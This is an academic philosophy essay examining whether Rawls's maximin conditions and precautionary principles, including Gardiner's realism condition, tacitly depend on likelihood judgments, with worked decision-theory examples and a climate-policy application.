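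The parties in the original position don't have to check whether they are ignorant of likelihoods, because Rawls stipulates that they are. In the 1971 edition, the veil excluded "all but the vaguest knowledge" of likelihoods, and the parties had "strong reasons for being wary" of probability calculations. In the revised edition, the veil excludes all such knowledge, and the parties have no basis for these calculations. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that allowing or forbidding probabilities in the original position is a choice between moral ideals, not a technical question in decision theory. If so, Rawls can stipulate the parties' ignorance for moral reasons. He did not stipulate that they follow maximin, which he said in 1974 "would indeed have been no argument at all", as Mandle reports. Someone who wants to use maximin outside the thought experiment, however, has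 to find out whether she is in fact ignorant of the likelihoods.

### Which possibilities count?

Rawls illustrates the unacceptability condition with the principle of utility. Some people have held that this principle could justify slavery or serfdom under some conditions, or at least serious violations of liberty, if others gained enough. In 1971 Rawls wrote that there was no need to consider whether this was true, "or the likelihood that the requisite conditions obtain". He only wanted an example of a conception of justice that might have outcomes the parties could not accept. But if we apply this remark about likelihood to the choice itself, an intolerable outcome counts against an option however improbable it is, which is how maximin came to rule out the flight to Chicago. Rawls cut the words about likelihood from the revised edition but kept the rest of the example.

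Soon afterwards Rawls is much stricter about which possibilities count. He discusses a series of choices in which maximin gives up ever larger gains, and says that such possibilities "cannot arise in real cases" because the feasible options are too restricted. He therefore excludes some combinations of payoffs before anyone compares the worst outcomes.

Ruling out a case by logic or the laws of nature would involve no likelihood judgment. Rawls says that a choice is well defined only if natural laws and other constraints limit the alternatives. But the reasons he gives here are about how economies usually behave. He relies on the idea that in a competitive economy with an open class system, excessive inequalities "will not be the rule". He also says that inequalities have "a persistent tendency" to level out, though he admits that nothing guarantees they will be insignificant. These are loose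 likelihood judgments, and they support the claim that the troublesome cases are rare or short-lived much better than the claim that such cases cannot arise.

Rawls is less generous to similar arguments from utilitarians. When critics object that utilitarianism might permit slavery, utilitarians answer that, given what societies are like, slavery would not normally maximize utility. In 1971 Rawls replied that their assumptions "may be only probably true, or even doubtfully so", and that the parties would prefer to secure their liberties directly. He thus counts a remote possibility against average utility but sets aside remote possibilities that count against his own principle. The difference in stakes partly justifies this, since losing one's freedom is far worse than living under a rule that gives odd results about pennies. But although high stakes are a reason to give a remote possibility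 more weight, they don't help to decide whether an outcome is possible.

### What did Rawls change in 2001?

Three decades after the original book, Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, stated the conditions again and changed their relative importance.

| Condition | 1971 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowledge of likelihoods is impossible or extremely insecure | The parties have no reliable basis for estimating the probabilities of the social circumstances that affect their fundamental interests |
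| Small gains | The chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum | The guaranteed minimum is quite satisfactory |
| Unacceptability | The rejected options have outcomes one can hardly accept | The worst outcomes of all the other options are significantly below the guaranteed minimum |

In the new version, no condition has to hold fully. If the other options' worst outcomes are altogether intolerable, maximin is sensible as long as the guaranteed minimum is reasonably satisfactory and the knowledge condition holds at least partly. When Rawls compares his principles with average utility, he gives the knowledge condition "a relatively minor role" and rests the argument on the other two.

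He plays it down because it "raises difficult points in the theory of probability", which he would rather avoid. He stipulates that well-founded beliefs about probability must rest on at least some established facts or well-supported beliefs, and acknowledges that a general Bayesian view does not fit this requirement. He argues that the parties lack the necessary facts. They know that conditions in their society make a constitutional democracy possible, but not whether its people have the political will for one. He says that Germany between 1870 and 1945 had the economy, technology and educated population, but not the will. There have been more aristocracies, theocracies and dictatorships than democracies in history, but Rawls thinks it would be mere speculation to conclude that they are more likely in the parties' own society. The parties don't know this history anyway.

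The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the change to suggest that choosing Rawls's principles would still be more rational if the parties knew something about their chances. That seems right up to a point, but if the parties knew that a utilitarian society would restrict anyone's liberty only once in a billion cases, they would need another reason to reject it.

An earlier analysis of the argument shows why. Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, interprets Rawls as relying on what Hubin calls quasi-dominance. An option is quasi-dominant if it does roughly as well as its rivals, or better, in every state, and vastly better in at least one. To illustrate, Hubin converts Rawls's table of monetary gains into utilities for someone who cares little about gains above $500:

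| | d1 | d2 | d3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | −7 | −8 | 5 |
| c2 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| c3 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Someone who chooses d3 gives up at most 0.6 if c2 or c3 obtains, and is at least 12 better off if c1 obtains. An option that was never worse than its rivals would be worth choosing without considering probabilities. But d3 is sometimes slightly worse, so Hubin says that choosing it is reasonable only if the states in which it does much better have a "non-negligible" combined probability. This threshold may be very low when the bad outcome is terrible and the sacrifice is small, but the small-gains and unacceptability conditions do not remove it.

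Rawls has another argument for focusing on the worst outcome, which does not depend on quasi-dominance. The parties must make their agreement in good faith. Someone who agrees to principles of justice must live by them willingly even if she ends up in the worst position they allow, whereas a gambler who loses can try to recover her position. Rawls concludes that if one conception of justice could lead to positions the parties could not accept, and another never would, they must agree to the second. This gives them a reason to consider the worst case whether or not they expect it.

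Even so, the argument needs a limit on which cases count. People take out mortgages in good faith although a war or a serious illness could leave them unable to pay. If good faith required being able to keep an agreement in every conceivable circumstance, hardly anyone could agree to anything. In 1971 Rawls required the parties to be able to honour their agreement "under all relevant and foreseeable circumstances". This is more sensible, but it doesn't explain how to decide which circumstances are relevant. A natural test is whether a circumstance is likely enough to matter.

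A similar limit appears in the new account of the unacceptability condition. Rawls now assumes that there are "realistic social circumstances" in which the principle of utility would require or allow restrictions on basic rights. He replaces the example of slavery or serfdom with a society in which a large majority benefits from limiting the political liberties and religious freedoms of small, weak minorities. This makes the argument more convincing, because such societies are easy to imagine and many have existed. By assuming realistic circumstances, Rawls also retreats from the remark that likelihood need not be considered, unless a circumstance can be realistic without being at all likely. Stephen Gardiner later made realism a separate condition.

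Rawls also narrowed his use of maximin. He later used it to support the equal basic liberties, but said that it gives little support to his principle about economic inequality, and called his failure to explain this in 1971 "a serious fault". He did not use maximin to choose between options that all protect the basic liberties and provide a social minimum.

### What counts as a satisfactory minimum?

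The greater weight on the small-gains condition makes it more important to know what counts as a satisfactory minimum. The political philosophers Brian Barry and Allen Buchanan objected that Rawls had not defined this. Alexander Kaufman has defended him against the charge.

Hubin develops the worry into a dilemma. If the minimum is modest enough that some principle could plausibly guarantee it to everyone, people who have it will still care about having more. Hubin points out that most Americans are well above any reasonable minimum, but they don't regard a $5,000 raise as only slightly better than a $500 one. If the minimum is so high that further gains hardly matter, there may be too little for any principle to guarantee it to everyone. The right level also depends on a person's aims, which the parties don't know. A scholar, for example, needs much less money than someone who wants to win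 the America's Cup.

Much of the material for a reply is in Rawls's later book, where he admits that he had never expressly said what the guaranteed minimum was, and that some readers had taken it to be a natural level of subsistence below which utility drops towards minus infinity. He defines it there as the situation of the least advantaged people in a society that fully realises his two principles. This minimum is satisfactory because it protects the fundamental interests of free and equal citizens, who have secure liberties, fair opportunities, and enough income and wealth to make use of them.

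This answer works well for liberties. A person who can practise her religion freely may have little to gain from the greater liberty her faith would have only if it turned out to be dominant, and Rawls argues that she would not risk her existing freedom for it. The answer is weaker for income, because there is no clear point at which having more stops mattering. Hubin's examples are all about money, and Rawls concedes much of their force by not resting his economic principle on maximin.

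Hubin takes a further objection from the philosopher R. M. Hare. If the parties mainly want to be sure of a satisfactory minimum, they could adopt a rule that guarantees it to everyone and then maximises utility above it. Such a rule protects them from the intolerable outcomes as well as Rawls's principles do. When several options guarantee an acceptable minimum, the desire to be safe is no reason to prefer the one whose minimum is highest.

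Someone can judge a minimum satisfactory without any view about likelihood, because that is a judgment of value. To say that an option guarantees the minimum is to claim that it would provide at least that much in every state under consideration. Rawls describes the position of the least advantaged "given reasonably favorable conditions" and assumes that people will comply with the principles they adopt. In a thought experiment, he can leave out the states in which institutions collapse or people ignore the rules. Someone facing a real choice needs a reason to leave those states out before she can call a minimum guaranteed, and the usual reason is that they are too unlikely to matter.

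## Does calling an outcome unacceptable set a probability threshold?

Rawls's unacceptability condition requires only that the rejected options have outcomes one can hardly accept. This sounds like a judgment of value, but someone who makes it may also commit herself to a probability threshold without naming one. If she says how bad an outcome is and how much she would give up to avoid it, her answers determine how likely it must be before caution has the higher expected utility.

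### The break-even probability

Suppose a cautious option yields a utility of 0 in every state. A risky option yields a gain of g in the good state and a loss of L in the bad state. If the bad state has probability p, the expected utility of the risky option is:

(1 − p)g − pL = g − p(g + L)

The cautious option has the higher expected utility when p exceeds the break-even probability, g/(g + L), and the risky option does when p is below it.

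| Gain in the good state (g) | Loss in the bad state (L) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1/11 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1/1,001 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The formula also applies when the cautious option is not worth 0. In any choice between two options with one good and one bad state, g is how much worse the cautious option does in the good state, and L is how much better it does in the bad one. The threshold is therefore 3/(3 + 15), or one in six, in the earlier umbrella example, and 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, in the example of Harsanyi's traveller.

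The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of g to L. It is the same for a possible loss of a million against a possible gain of a million as for a loss of 1 against a gain of 1. A terrible outcome therefore does not lower the threshold if the possible gain is equally large, which helps to explain why Rawls wanted his conditions to hold at the same time. The small-gains condition makes g small and the unacceptability condition makes L large, and each lowers the threshold.

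The formula also gives a value for the threshold that Hubin found in Rawls's argument. Rawls's phrase "very little, if anything" covers both the case where g is 0 and the case where it is above 0. When g is 0, caution can never turn out worse, so someone who chooses it needs to think only that the bad state is possible. When g is above 0, a defender of caution still needs a judgment of likelihood, but the two conditions weaken it from "more than one in eleven" to "more than one in a thousand" in the table.

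A lower threshold is easier to exceed, but it isn't always easier to tell whether a probability exceeds it. Most people could say whether a familiar event has more than a one-in-eleven chance of happening, but few could do the same for an unprecedented event and a threshold of one in a million.

### Unacceptable outcomes and unacceptable risks

When we call an outcome unacceptable, we judge only its value, but when we call a risk unacceptable, we also judge how likely the outcome is. Hardly anyone would call death in a plane crash an acceptable outcome, yet most people find flying an acceptable risk. Conversely, people can live with a broken leg, but an 80% chance of one would be an unacceptable risk for an afternoon's sledging.

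Rawls wrote in 1971 that the rejected options have outcomes one can hardly accept, and he added that the situation involves "grave risks". A risk may be grave because the outcome would be terrible, however unlikely it is, or because the outcome would be terrible and is also fairly likely.

If the condition concerns only outcomes, a chooser can check it without judging likelihood, but a great many choices will satisfy it, including flying to Chicago and driving to the shops. The other conditions then have to exclude these cases. The flight fails the small-gains condition because the traveller much prefers the Chicago job, and it fails the knowledge condition because she can look up the accident record.

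If the condition concerns risks, it can exclude the flight by itself, but only because someone has already judged a crash to be improbable. Maximin would also add little, because a person who has established that a risk is unacceptable already has her reason for not taking it.

It is therefore better to read the condition as being about outcomes, which is also how Rawls worded it in 2001. This reading leaves open how bad an outcome must be.

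### A very large loss, or one that nothing can make up for?

An outcome one can hardly accept might be a very large but finite loss. In that case a break-even probability exists whether or not anyone states it. A person unsure whether the loss is 1,000 or 10,000 times as large as the gain still has a threshold, though a vague one, somewhere between about one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The philosopher John Broome argues that even human extinction is finitely bad, since we are a finite species on a finite planet. If he is right, extinction also has a break-even probability, though it may be extremely low.

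On a stricter reading, an unacceptable outcome is one that no gain could compensate for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred similarly understands the small-gains condition in terms of incommensurability, meaning that some outcomes are so bad that potential gains cannot outweigh them. But in *Justifying precautionary policies*, Aldred (2013) argues that uncertainty and incommensurability can justify precaution in combination, and that the more there is of one, the less a defender needs of the other.

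Incommensurability also has a weaker sense, which would not support caution. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) describes two options as incommensurable when one permissible way of evaluating them ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. Someone torn between patriotism and pacifism may be in this position. If avoiding a catastrophe and obtaining a large benefit were incommensurable in this sense, neither would clearly take priority, and the chooser might be permitted to pursue either. Aldred's reading needs the stronger claim that the catastrophe always outweighs the benefit in order to conclude that she must avoid the catastrophe.

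The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches built a formal model of that stronger claim using lexical utilities. Stefánsson (2024) explains in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that the basic model gives each outcome two scores. The first is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not, and the second measures ordinary costs and benefits. The chooser compares the options' expected first scores and uses the second scores only to break a tie.

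An option's expected first score is the negative of its probability of catastrophe. In the choice between 0 and a gamble on +g or −L, if the loss counts as a catastrophe, the risky option scores −p and the cautious option scores 0. The cautious option is therefore better for any p above 0, however large g is, which makes the small-gains condition redundant.

This removes the break-even probability but not the need for likelihood judgments. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three drugs for an otherwise fatal disease. All three cure it, but they trigger a fatal reaction with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously give the third. Plain maximin cannot select it, because the worst outcome of each drug is death. Treating death as infinitely bad does not help either, since an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability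 is still infinite, which makes all three drugs equally bad. The lexical model selects the third drug by comparing probabilities.

*Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha, 2023) extends the model to choices with several possible catastrophes. When the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can occur, the extended model requires the chooser to minimise the expected number of them, which again requires probabilities. On the lexical reading, she can avoid likelihood judgments only if the cautious option has no chance of catastrophe.

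### Why the strict reading needs a cut-off

Even when caution does eliminate the catastrophe, the strict reading gives too much weight to far-fetched dangers. Smith considers someone who could drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, where the drive has a one in 100 million chance of killing somebody. If avoiding a death has lexical priority over relieving headaches, she must not make the drive, no matter how many friends' headaches it would relieve.

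Stefánsson's example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the physics laboratory CERN. Before its first run in 2008, critics including the biochemistry professor Otto Rössler warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and courts dismissed attempts to stop the project. Stefánsson thinks that CERN and the courts were right to go ahead, but that they could not justifiably have been completely certain that Rössler was wrong. On the lexical model, any remaining doubt would have been enough to forbid the experiment, however valuable it was.

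The usual repair is a de minimis threshold, a probability below which the chooser may ignore a possible harm. The legal scholar Matthew Adler finds such thresholds throughout American risk regulation. In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), he says that a decision procedure has a de minimis criterion if officials must determine whether an outcome's probability is above or below a low threshold and give the answer some role in the choice. With a threshold of two in 100 million, the drive to the pharmacy becomes permissible. But someone who adopts this repair has brought back an explicit judgment of likelihood.

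Crossing the de minimis threshold also has a more drastic effect than crossing the break-even probability. Near the break-even probability, the cautious and risky options are about equally good, so misjudging p slightly does little harm. On the lexical model, a slight increase in p can rule out the risky option however large its benefits. Stefánsson imagines a second dissenting professor whose testimony raises the probability of a black hole from just below the threshold to just above it, making an experiment unacceptable that would have been acceptable the day before. The exact cut-off therefore matters more when a person is less willing to trade other benefits against catastrophe.

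The line between a bad outcome and an unacceptable one raises a similar difficulty. In another of Stefánsson's examples, a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown regards some number of intensive-care patients, x, as catastrophic. Its advisers agree that without a lockdown there will be at most x − 1 patients, and the economic benefits of staying open seem to outweigh that harm. Then a little-trusted adviser predicts x patients. If there is any chance that he is right, no economic benefit can justify staying open, even though the two predictions differ by only one patient.

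The government could say instead that the line is vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. But then it should prefer a policy with one more patient and a large enough economic gain, and keep making such trades until it reaches a policy that is clearly catastrophic and worse than the one it started with. Its choices then form a cycle, unless at some step it has no permissible choice. Stefánsson accepts for the sake of argument that extinction may be different, since humanity either survives or does not. A sharp line is more natural there, but the chooser still has to ask how small a chance of extinction she may ignore.

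Bartha and DesRoches defend lexical utilities on practical grounds. They suggest that these may be a good approximation when a chooser's preferences leave no room for trade-offs "given the realistic range of utilities and probabilities". For example, if no available gain exceeds 100 and the loss is a billion, the break-even probability is at most about one in ten million. Someone sure that every probability she faces is higher than that can safely act as if no gain could compensate for the loss. This is a sensible way to simplify a difficult decision, but it treats the strict reading as shorthand for the finite one and relies on a realistic range of probabilities as well as utilities.

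Many advocates of precaution seem closer to the finite reading. Stefánsson's earlier paper, *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, reports that most who defend precaution as a decision rule accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, because they do not want to be absolutists. They cannot combine those trade-offs with a strict ban. Suppose a rule forbids choosing whichever of two options is sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe, setting aside negligible probabilities. Stewart proves that this rule is inconsistent with permitting the more dangerous option in even one such choice. The contradiction is fairly easy to see, but the proof does not assume that catastrophes and ordinary goods are comparable, so claiming that they are incommensurable does not avoid it.

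Rawls's own view is harder to classify. His phrase "hardly accept" suggests a very great but finite loss. Yet he also gives the basic liberties strict priority over economic gains in reasonably favourable conditions, which fits the lexical reading. On either reading, most real choices require a judgment of likelihood, in the form of a break-even probability on the finite reading and a de minimis threshold on the lexical one.

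### Are the conditions trivial?

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses the objection that maximin gives obvious advice when the small-gains condition holds and the possible loss is enormous, but has no defence when the condition fails. If people can eliminate an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, he writes, they might as well pay it. But the precautions that governments argue about are seldom so cheap. Rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, for instance, could raise energy prices and increase unemployment and poverty.

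Sunstein lists four objections from weakest to strongest and puts this one first, so he does not consider it decisive. The conditions are useful partly because they show when maximin would be a mistake. He imagines a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin selects the ban. If those are the only two possibilities, the ban has the higher expected value only if the loss is more than 99.5% likely. An official does not need to know the probability of either outcome to see that the small-gains condition fails here.

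The advice is trivial when g is 0, but not when g is small. A chooser can't compare expected utilities without a probability for the bad state, and if she has none, she still has to decide. She therefore needs an option that does better across nearly all probabilities. Caution is such an option if g is 1 and L is 1,000, because it has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of the bad state is above 1/1,001.

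This reply is good, but "nearly all" can mislead. It would be a mistake to infer that the true probability is unlikely to lie in the bottom thousandth of the range, because that treats every value of p as equally likely. This is the principle of insufficient reason again, applied to probabilities instead of states. The chance of a crash on a commercial flight, for example, lies well inside the bottom thousandth.

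A safer version of the reply relies on the size of the possible mistakes. Caution can turn out at most 1 worse than the risky option, while the risky option can turn out 1,000 worse than caution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule, minimax regret, that compares options this way. An option's regret in a given state is the most the chooser could have had in that state minus what the option yields. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, and unlike maximin it requires measured utilities. In the simple choice between 0 and a gamble, minimax regret selects caution whenever L is greater than g. When Rawls's conditions hold, L is much greater than g, so minimax regret agrees with maximin, and neither rule uses a probability.

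Both rules would still tell the chooser to be cautious if she learned that the bad state had a probability of one in a billion. A rule that Stewart discusses avoids this by letting her use whatever evidence she has. She first discards every option that would not have the highest expected utility on any probability her evidence permits. She then applies the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule to the remaining options, picking the one whose lowest expected utility is highest. Here is how the rule works when g is 100 and L is 1,000, so that the break-even probability is one in eleven, or about 9%:

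| Probabilities of the bad state that the evidence permits | Options left after the first step | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | Both | Cautious |
| 2% to 30% | Both | Cautious |
| 0% to 5% | Risky only | Risky |

The first step also removes options that would not be best at any probability, such as option C, which maximin selected in an earlier example. Under the rule, a chooser should take the precaution even if she does not believe that the danger's probability exceeds the break-even point. She needs only to find that her evidence does not rule this out, which is the same weak judgment of likelihood that the knowledge condition requires when evidence is poor but not worthless.

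Small costs can also add up. Sunstein imagines a society facing as many as 1,000 hazards that might be catastrophic but have unknown probabilities, and less terrible ones that are up to 90% likely. Removing any one hazard is expensive but affordable. If the society follows maximin, it may exhaust its resources on the catastrophic hazards and have nothing left for harms that are highly likely. Cheaper precautions raise the same problem. Giving up 1 to avoid a possible loss of 1,000 seems worthwhile, but a thousand such precautions cost as much as the loss. A society that cannot afford them all has to decide which dangers to address first, and the obvious way is by likelihood.

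### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Another way to defend caution is to keep the probabilities but give worse outcomes more weight than expected utility does. The philosopher Lara Buchak calls this maximising risk-weighted expected utility. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) illustrates it with a choice between law school and music school. A successful career has a utility of 1 in law and 10 in music, and failure in either has a utility of 0. The chance of success is 0.99 in law and 0.1 in music, so music school has a slightly higher expected utility (1) than law school (0.99).

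A cautious person might instead weight success by the square of its probability and give the rest of the weight to failure. Law school is then worth 0.99² × 1, or about 0.98, while music school is worth 0.1² × 10, or 0.1. Law school now ranks far above music school, although the probabilities and utilities have not changed.

Unlike maximin, this approach takes every outcome into account. Buchak describes a job at a start-up company with four possible outcomes, whose utilities are 7, 6, 4 and 1 and whose probabilities are 0.01, 0.29, 0.5 and 0.2. The expected utility is 4.01. To find the risk-weighted value, we start with the worst outcome, 1, and add each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well:

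1 + (0.8² × 3) + (0.3² × 2) + (0.01² × 1) ≈ 3.10

Maximin would value the job at 1, whatever the chances of success.

Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes, but only within limits. It would be unreasonable to choose law out of caution given a 98% chance of succeeding as a musician, or to choose music given a chance of one in a thousand. Maximin can violate the first limit, because it would select law even at 98% if failure at law were only slightly better than failure at music.

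Giving bad outcomes extra weight lowers the probability threshold but doesn't eliminate it. With the squared weighting, a risky option that yields +100 or −1,000 becomes worse than a certain 0 when the bad state's probability exceeds about 4.7%, compared with 9.1% under expected utility. If the possible gain is only 1, the threshold is about one in 2,000 with the squared weighting and one in 1,001 under expected utility. A more cautious weighting would lower it further, but it reaches zero only if all the weight goes on the worst outcome, as in maximin.

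Buchak offers an alternative to the precautionary principle in climate policy. She argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should presume that they would give bad outcomes as much weight as anyone reasonably could. Since climate policy affects future people, we should accept very costly measures to reduce even a fairly small risk of disaster. How costly depends on the size of that risk, so her argument explicitly depends on a judgment of likelihood. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, she argues that this kind of caution is a better basis for the precautionary principle than pessimism about unknown probabilities.

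She has a strong case when probabilities are available, because a person can have good reason to avoid a disaster even if they know exactly how likely it is. But her method works by squaring a probability, so someone who has none for the bad state can't use it.

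## What does Gardiner's precautionary principle add to Rawls's conditions?

Environmental regulators often face dangers for which nobody has a usable probability, and many governments have adopted a precautionary principle for such cases. The principle is that it is better to be safe than sorry, but versions of it differ in strength. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further. They said that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and that those who propose an activity should bear the burden of proof.

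The Rio wording is very weak. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, endorse the criticism that it requires nobody to take precautions. A government can do nothing and still comply, as long as it does not give scientific uncertainty as its excuse. Other versions are very strong. Delegates to a 1994 conference on European seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety is sufficient reason to stop it.

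In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner looked for a version of the precautionary principle between these extremes. Under his Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, one should follow maximin when Rawls's three conditions hold and the outcomes considered are "realistic" in some adequate sense. The realism condition, which Gardiner added, answers an argument that had made strong versions of the principle look incoherent.

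### How imagined catastrophes condemn precautions

The philosopher Neil Manson published the argument in 2002. He directed it at what he called the catastrophe principle, on which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to require precautions against it. A possibility in this sense is anything that our knowledge does not rule out. One of Manson's examples, which Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, retells, is the American government's decision whether to cut carbon emissions under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty of 1997. The argument runs as follows:

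1. If an activity might cause a catastrophe, the government must prevent or stop it.
2. Continued high emissions might cause an environmental catastrophe, so the government must cut them.
3. Deep cuts might cause a global depression, then chaos, and finally a dictatorship in the United States, which would also be a catastrophe.
4. The government must therefore not make deep cuts.
5. So it must cut emissions and must not cut them.

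A treaty on emissions is very unlikely to end in dictatorship, but a defender of the catastrophe principle cannot give this reply, because she has agreed that likelihood does not matter. She also cannot solve the problem by adding that a precaution must not itself risk catastrophe. With enough imagination, anyone can describe a disaster that might follow from any precaution, so the amended principle would never require us to take one.

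Manson compares the problem to a well-known objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a small chance of heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Critics answered that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing on such grounds, and Pascal's reasoning applies equally well to that god.

John Weckert and James Moor tried to avoid the contradiction by arguing that the duty not to cause harm is generally stronger than the duty to do good, so a precaution can be right even if it prevents some benefit. This helps when a precaution does nothing worse than prevent a benefit. But as Clarke replies, the American government would be partly responsible for the unrest in Manson's story, just as it is partly responsible for climate change, so its duty not to cause harm applies to both.

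Maximin does avoid the contradiction, because it compares options instead of judging each one separately, so it never rules out all of them. If both cutting emissions and carrying on as before could end in catastrophe, maximin selects the one whose worst case is less bad.

But mere possibilities are a problem for maximin too. Suppose that the worst realistic result of cutting emissions is a modest loss of income, and the worst realistic result of carrying on is a climate catastrophe. Maximin selects the cuts. If we add Manson's dictatorship as a possible result of the cuts, the choice depends on whether that dictatorship would be worse than the climate catastrophe, and someone can always imagine a harsher one. Rawls's conditions also fail, because the guaranteed minimum is now a disaster and everyone cares a great deal about doing better than that. If imagined disasters counted, Rawls's small-gains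 condition would hardly ever hold, so Gardiner needs some way to exclude them.

### Don't Rawls's own conditions exclude fantasies?

The realism condition also has to exclude imagined dangers when nothing offsets them. Suppose someone tells you to tap the doorframe whenever you leave home, because failing to do so might cause an earthquake. Tapping takes almost no effort, and an earthquake would be unacceptable. Nobody has collected statistics on doorframes and earthquakes, so you might think the knowledge condition holds too. If it does, maximin requires you to tap the doorframe for the rest of your life.

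A defender of Rawls could say that the knowledge condition does not hold here, because we know enough about earthquakes to be confident that doorframes don't cause them. That is right, but the reply rules out the fantasy by judging it extremely improbable. If the knowledge condition requires only that we have no numerical probability or no data, fantasies easily satisfy it, since hardly anyone studies them.

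The realism condition therefore adds something to Rawls's three conditions. It limits which outcomes go on the list before anyone looks for the worst one, whereas Rawls's conditions apply once the list is made. Rawls could stipulate what his parties had to consider, but someone deciding about a power station or a new drug has to make the list herself.

### What does "realistic" mean?

Gardiner says fairly little about what makes an outcome realistic. He contrasts uncertain but realistic outcomes with purely theoretical ones, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his condition as requiring that we consider only credible threats. But "credible" means nearly the same as "realistic", so this explanation does not help settle disputed cases. According to Clarke, Gardiner admits that he has not made much progress towards a principled distinction.

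This is a serious gap because any such test must be compatible with the knowledge condition. A chooser must know enough about a danger to call it realistic, but not enough to assign it a reliable probability. Turner and Hartzell describe a similar difficulty for the Wingspread Statement. Every risky activity poses a threat if the slightest indication of harm counts as one, but requiring substantial scientific evidence would exclude the uncertain cases that the principle's supporters wanted it to cover.

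A danger can still be realistic when we have no reliable probability for it. Someone who digs up an unexploded shell in her garden knows that old shells can go off, but she may have no idea whether the chance of this one exploding is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The danger is realistic on any sensible account, and Gardiner's principle rightly implies that she should leave the shell alone. Easy cases like this show that the two requirements are compatible, but they don't settle what to do about a danger that some experts take seriously and others dismiss.

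### Insurance

Gardiner supports his principle partly by showing that it gives sensible advice in familiar cases, such as buying insurance. A homeowner who pays $300 a year to insure a $300,000 house against fire will hardly miss the money, and losing the house without compensation would be unacceptable. A house fire is also clearly a realistic possibility.

The knowledge condition fits less well. The homeowner may not know the chance of a fire, but the insurer can estimate it from records, and the price partly reflects that estimate. If a fire destroys the whole house and the policy pays its full value, the insurer breaks even on average when the yearly chance of a fire is one in a thousand. It must also cover its running costs, so it presumably estimates a lower chance. A buyer who works this out has an upper limit on the probability but can still sensibly buy the policy, because losing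 her home would be more than a thousand times as bad for her as losing $300.

Expected utility therefore explains her choice as well as maximin does, as long as we measure utility and not just money. The example shows that Gardiner's principle matches common sense in this case, but it doesn't show that people ordinarily ignore probabilities. Most people would refuse to pay a separate premium against damage by falling satellites, presumably because such damage is too unlikely.

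Clarke raises a more general doubt about appeals to everyday caution, using an example from the philosopher Per Sandin. A hiker decides not to drink from a stream because there might be a dead reindeer upstream. He seems to think only about the danger, as a follower of a strong precautionary principle would. Yet if he were badly dehydrated, he would probably feel a strong urge to drink, which suggests that he had been unconsciously keeping track of the drawbacks of caution. Clarke does not claim that psychologists have established this, but if it is right, people who appear to follow a precautionary rule may be weighing the benefits of caution against its drawbacks.

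### Climate change

Gardiner applies the principle mainly to climate change, which he considers a paradigm case for it. *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (Gardiner 2004), a survey published two years before the paper on precaution, had already covered much of what someone would need to check whether the conditions hold.

For the knowledge condition, he points to the unreliability of economic forecasts. Under some models, the best policy was to make only limited cuts in emissions for the next two or three decades, while under others it was to act immediately. As the philosopher John Broome argued, society will change over the relevant period in ways that are "utterly unpredictable to us now", so detailed cost-benefit analysis is impossible.

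Some of the disagreement between models, though, is about how much future costs should count, not how likely they are. Economists usually discount future costs, counting them a fixed percentage less for each year of delay. Gardiner cites a calculation about Denmark, whose real estate was worth about $238 billion at the time. At a discount rate of 5%, losing all of it to flooding 500 years from now would count as a loss of about $6 today. A lower rate would make that figure much larger, even if the flood were certain. Disputes about the discount rate are a good reason to distrust a cost-benefit figure, but they don't show that we are ignorant of the probabilities.

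The evidence for the small-gains condition came from the economist Thomas Schelling, who considered a climate programme that permanently cost the United States 2% of its national product. Average income, which he expected to double by 2060, would double by 2062 instead. Bjørn Lomborg, a prominent opponent of deep emissions cuts, accepted the 2% figure and agreed that such a cost would not send anyone "to the poorhouse". But he thought the money would do more good as direct aid to poor countries. This is a strong objection to the claim that the small-gains condition holds, because a sum an average American would barely notice could matter a great deal to someone else.

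The unacceptability and realism conditions depend on how bad the effects of warming could be. Broome wrote that they will certainly be long-lived and are "almost certainly large, probably bad, and possibly disastrous". The first three descriptions are plainly likelihood judgments. "Possibly" might not be, but if it meant only that nobody can rule out a disaster, Manson could say the same of the dictatorship in his example, so an advocate of cutting emissions needs it to mean more.

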